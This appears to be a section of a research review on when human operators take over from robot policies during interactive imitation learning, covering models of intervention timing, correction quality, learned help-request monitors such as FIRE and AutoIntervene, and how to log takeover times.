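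To judge the robot's behaviour at each step, the team trained a very good reference policy for each task, along with a value function V*(s). V*(s) is higher when the reference policy needs fewer steps to finish from state s. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the value is about 0.37 for a state 100 steps from success and about 0.61 for a state 50 steps away.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover should have been worse than its other actions. In fact they were about equally good. The difference lay in how much progress the robot had made over the preceding steps. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant and every task. The team therefore models the probability of a takeover at step t as

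- α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- β otherwise

where k is the number of steps the person looks back, δ is the least progress they will accept, α is the chance of a takeover when progress has stalled and β is the chance when it hasn't.

This pattern makes a very early takeover hard. Suppose the operator in the peg example judges progress over the last second, or 20 steps. At step 250, the robot was still carrying the peg successfully for half of that second, and the peg was tilting for the other half. By step 260, the peg has been tilting for the whole second. An operator who tries to act at the first deviation may therefore act noticeably after it.

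The model predicts the timing of individual takeovers only weakly. On held-out data, 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, and it caught 60.6% of all interventions. A rule based on the quality of single actions scored 11.4% and 44.9% on these measures, and random guessing at the human intervention rate scored 8.4% on both. Stalled progress thus roughly doubles the chance that a person will intervene.

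The team first taught the participants an intervention protocol, so they may have reacted to stalls partly because they had learned to look for them. If so, people can follow a timing rule at least approximately. A second group with a different protocol would have helped to separate the effect of instruction from that of habit.

#### How good the corrections were

The participants' corrections often failed to improve on the robot's action, and they were also less efficient than ordinary demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task would still take after each action and divided that by the number it would take after the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the human-controlled segments, the robot ended up further from success than at the takeover.

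These scores may be somewhat harsh because they measure distance from success along the reference policy's route. A person who prefers to grasp the object from the other side can score badly even with a workable plan. An operator who follows RaC's first rule and backs off before trying again would probably also score badly at first.

#### Comparing simulated supervisors with people

Many experiments on takeovers use simulated experts, so the team tested whether they lead to the same conclusions as people. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two of the tasks, in 48 runs. The team ranked the methods by final success and compared this ranking with the rankings from three simulated supervisors.

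The supervisor that reacts to stalled progress produced the same ranking of the six methods as the people did, a rank correlation of 1.0. Agreement was weaker for a supervisor that reacts to single bad actions and for one that intervenes at random. This is a small test, since it covers only six methods and two of them are versions of Q-OIL, and a matching order doesn't mean the success rates matched.

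Results with the supervisor that reacts to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. Wu and colleagues' simulated operator worked similarly. Experiments with such operators may therefore make cloning from corrections look better than it would with people. Zhu and colleagues' threshold model is probably more realistic, because its response also depends on what happened earlier.

#### Learning from imperfect takeovers

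Q-OIL, the learning method in the same paper, treats a takeover as a hint about what to try. Its bonus for human-controlled steps, b, enters the target of only one of its two critics:

- task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy is trained to follow the optimistic critic and, with a small weight, to imitate the corrections. Both targets estimate future value with the task critic, which never includes the bonus.

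The team used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA model on two tasks with a two-armed robot. The resulting model put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 trials. A similar method without the bonus succeeded in 0% and 30% of trials, with more human control during training. The comparison supports Q-OIL, but the experiment did not vary the timing of human takeovers.

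### Expected failure and the effort of taking over

*MILE* describes a person who looks ahead. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover is

- Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

where Q is the value of an action, a_h is the action the person would take, a_r is the action they expect from the robot, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal distribution.

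Suppose the operator thinks their own action is worth one unit more than the robot's. If taking over requires two units of effort, the probability of a takeover is Φ(−1), or 16%. A more convenient controller that reduces the effort to half a unit raises the probability to Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the model is right, two laboratories could give their operators the same instruction and get earlier takeovers in the one with the more convenient controller.

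Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm fitting an octagonal block into a box. The participants first watched three attempts to learn what to expect from the robot, then intervened about 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

But the model uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it does not capture people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. It therefore leaves out the behaviour required by an instruction to take over late. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include this model in their ranking test, so it is unclear which model fits people better. Both could be partly right, since a stall is a good reason to expect failure.

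If operators mostly react to stalls, telling them to take over sooner may have little effect until they can see what the robot is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* uses a headset that shows operators the robot's plan, and the headset may matter as much for early takeover as the instruction itself.

### Three operators on one task

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared three operators with different amounts of remote-control experience. Each taught a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack, over three rounds of 25 attempts with retraining after each round. The table shows, for the end of each round, the share of all steps recorded so far in which the operator was in control.

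| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

In the first round, the second operator was in control about twice as much as the others. This gap closed quickly, though that is hard to see in the running totals. If each round had about the same number of steps, the operators were in control for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the second and third rounds combined. The second operator may have become more selective, or the extra corrections may have produced a policy that needed less help, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

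These shares are also a poor measure of takeover timing. In the peg example, an operator who takes over at step 250 controls 130 of 620 steps, or 21%, and one who takes over at step 340 controls 180 of 760, or 24%. The takeovers are 4.5 seconds apart, yet the shares differ by only three percentage points. An operator who takes over often but briefly could also have the same share as one who takes over rarely but for a long time.

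### Letting a machine choose the moment

If people's timing varies so much, a machine could decide when they should take over. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, distinguishes methods in which a person decides when to intervene from those in which a learned monitor decides.

#### Stopping the robot and asking

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) made an early argument for such monitors in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*. They pointed out that an operator has to watch constantly, for an unknown number of attempts, and still react fast enough when something goes wrong. They expected this to be exhausting but did not measure fatigue or reaction times.

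Their system, FIRE, trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's. If the robot's behaviour looks unlike the expert's for β steps in a row, FIRE stops the robot and prompts the operator to say whether it was about to fail. If the operator says no, β rises by 1. If the operator has to stop the robot because FIRE missed a failure, β falls by 3. Ablett and colleagues made the second change larger because the operator has to react quickly to a missed failure but not to a false alarm.

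Stopping the robot means the safety margin no longer has to include the operator's reaction time, but the monitor has its own delay. In three simulated tasks, β had to be at least 30 to 50 steps, or three to five seconds of a seven- or eight-second attempt, for more than half of the predictions to be right. Ablett and colleagues also note that stopping suits only slow tasks. A peg that is already slipping may keep slipping after the arm stops.

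#### Alerts that people can ignore

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) measured how alerts affected people with divided attention. Twenty participants supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the objects it had detected. Each completed a ten-minute session without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned monitor. The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

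| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned monitor helped people explore more with less effort, but after more than a third of its alerts, people either did not intervene or gave help that did not work. The robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to resume useful exploration, with a standard deviation of about 10 seconds. The timing of help therefore still depends partly on the person, even when a machine chooses when to ask for it. The study was also limited to navigation, and the robot did not learn from the interventions.

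#### AutoIntervene against manual switching

Tang and Zhi's AutoIntervene transfers control automatically. Five times a second, it compares the camera images and the robot's planned actions with moments in the training data. After two mismatches in a row, it gives control to the operator. The policy keeps planning while the operator steers, and AutoIntervene returns control to the policy when two plans in a row pass a stricter test.

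Tang and Zhi compared this with an operator who switched control by hand in both directions, on seven tasks with a physical two-armed robot. In each of two rounds, both methods kept the human-controlled segments from five successful attempts per task and trained the policy by cloning. The table shows success in 25 unassisted trials after the second round and the total human steering time in the added data.

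| Task | Success, manual | Success, automatic | Steering, manual | Steering, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 56% | 72% | 287 s | 127 s |
| Passing a wooden potato between hands | 80% | 76% | 74 s | 50 s |
| Folding a towel | 100% | 96% | 145 s | 140 s |
| Packing a towel into a bag | 36% | 60% | 267 s | 171 s |
| Packing a box with a lid | 92% | 100% | 247 s | 130 s |
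| Sorting wooden plants | 56% | 72% | 157 s | 129 s |
| Packing a towel into a box | 60% | 84% | 83 s | 112 s |
| Average | 68.6% | 80.0% | 180 s | 123 s |

Automatic switching raised average success by 11.4 percentage points and used about a third less steering time. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the gain is 3 to 20 points, which accounts for chance in the test trials but not for the possibility that one method happened to collect better examples. Manual switching did better on two tasks, by one trial each.

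Both methods also beat the policy trained on ten additional full demonstrations, which averaged 56.0%. Those demonstrations took about 466 seconds per task to record, nearly four times as long as the steering with AutoIntervene.

Tang and Zhi think AutoIntervene did better because it returned control promptly. An operator who switches by hand may keep steering after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of what the policy can already do. This is plausible, since prompt returns also had a large effect on the share of useful data in the peg example. But AutoIntervene automated both the takeover and the return. Over the ten attempts per task, it saved about six seconds of steering per attempt, which could come from later takeovers, earlier returns or fewer interventions.

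Two more conditions would help separate the effect of automating the takeover from the effect of automating the return. In one, the person would decide when to take over and the monitor would decide when to return control to the robot. In the other, these roles would be swapped. Without these conditions, the result supports automating both decisions together, but doesn't show that a machine is better than a person at choosing when to take over.

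In a separate test, the robot had to open the lid of a box. Tang and Zhi moved the box five centimetres in ten attempts and left it in place in ten others. AutoIntervene handed over control in all ten disturbed attempts and in none of the undisturbed ones. It also returned control correctly each time. However, a takeover counted as correct if it happened at any time between the box being moved and three seconds after the failed grasp, so the test does not distinguish well between early and late takeovers. No human operator took the test.

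When Tang and Zhi removed the check on planned actions, AutoIntervene still took over correctly in 90% of the disturbed attempts, but it returned control correctly after only 56% of those takeovers. At least for this monitor, images alone were more reliable for deciding when to take over than when to return control.

### Recording the actual takeover times

Researchers comparing early and late takeover need to record when operators actually took over, because those times may differ from the instructed ones. Suppose a laboratory wants takeovers at steps 250 and 340 in the peg example. The early group reacts slowly and takes over at step 275 on average, while the late group gets nervous and takes over at step 300. The experiment then compares takeovers 25 steps apart instead of 90. If the resulting policies perform equally well, the laboratory learns little about the effect of a 90-step difference.

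Average reaction times are not enough, because they can obscure a few very slow reactions among many fast ones. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The researchers in that earlier study recommended reporting the full distribution of times. In a comparison of early and late takeover, the distribution would also show how much the two groups overlap.

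The takeover time also needs a precise definition. On Ai and colleagues' two-armed mobile robot, the operator takes over by touching the grip, but the commands then blend from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds. In the peg example, two seconds is nearly half the gap between the early and late takeovers. A log should therefore include the times when the operator touches the grip, when the operator has full control, and when control returns to the policy. Someone who does not know which instruction the operator had should mark when the deviation began.

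Much of this requires little extra work. Ai and colleagues already label every frame as human or robot control and store both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. The log should also keep failed rescues. Tang and Zhi used only interventions from successful attempts, and under that rule the training data would not show that an operator often waits too long.

Even when takeover times are recorded, the analysis should compare the groups as assigned, because that comparison measures the effect of the instruction. The recorded times show how much the instruction changed the timing.

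Steering skill can also distort the comparison. In Ai and colleagues' simulated tasks, a person decides when to take over and when to hand back, but a program carries out the correction. This setup could control for skill, because the same program would steer for both early and late operators.
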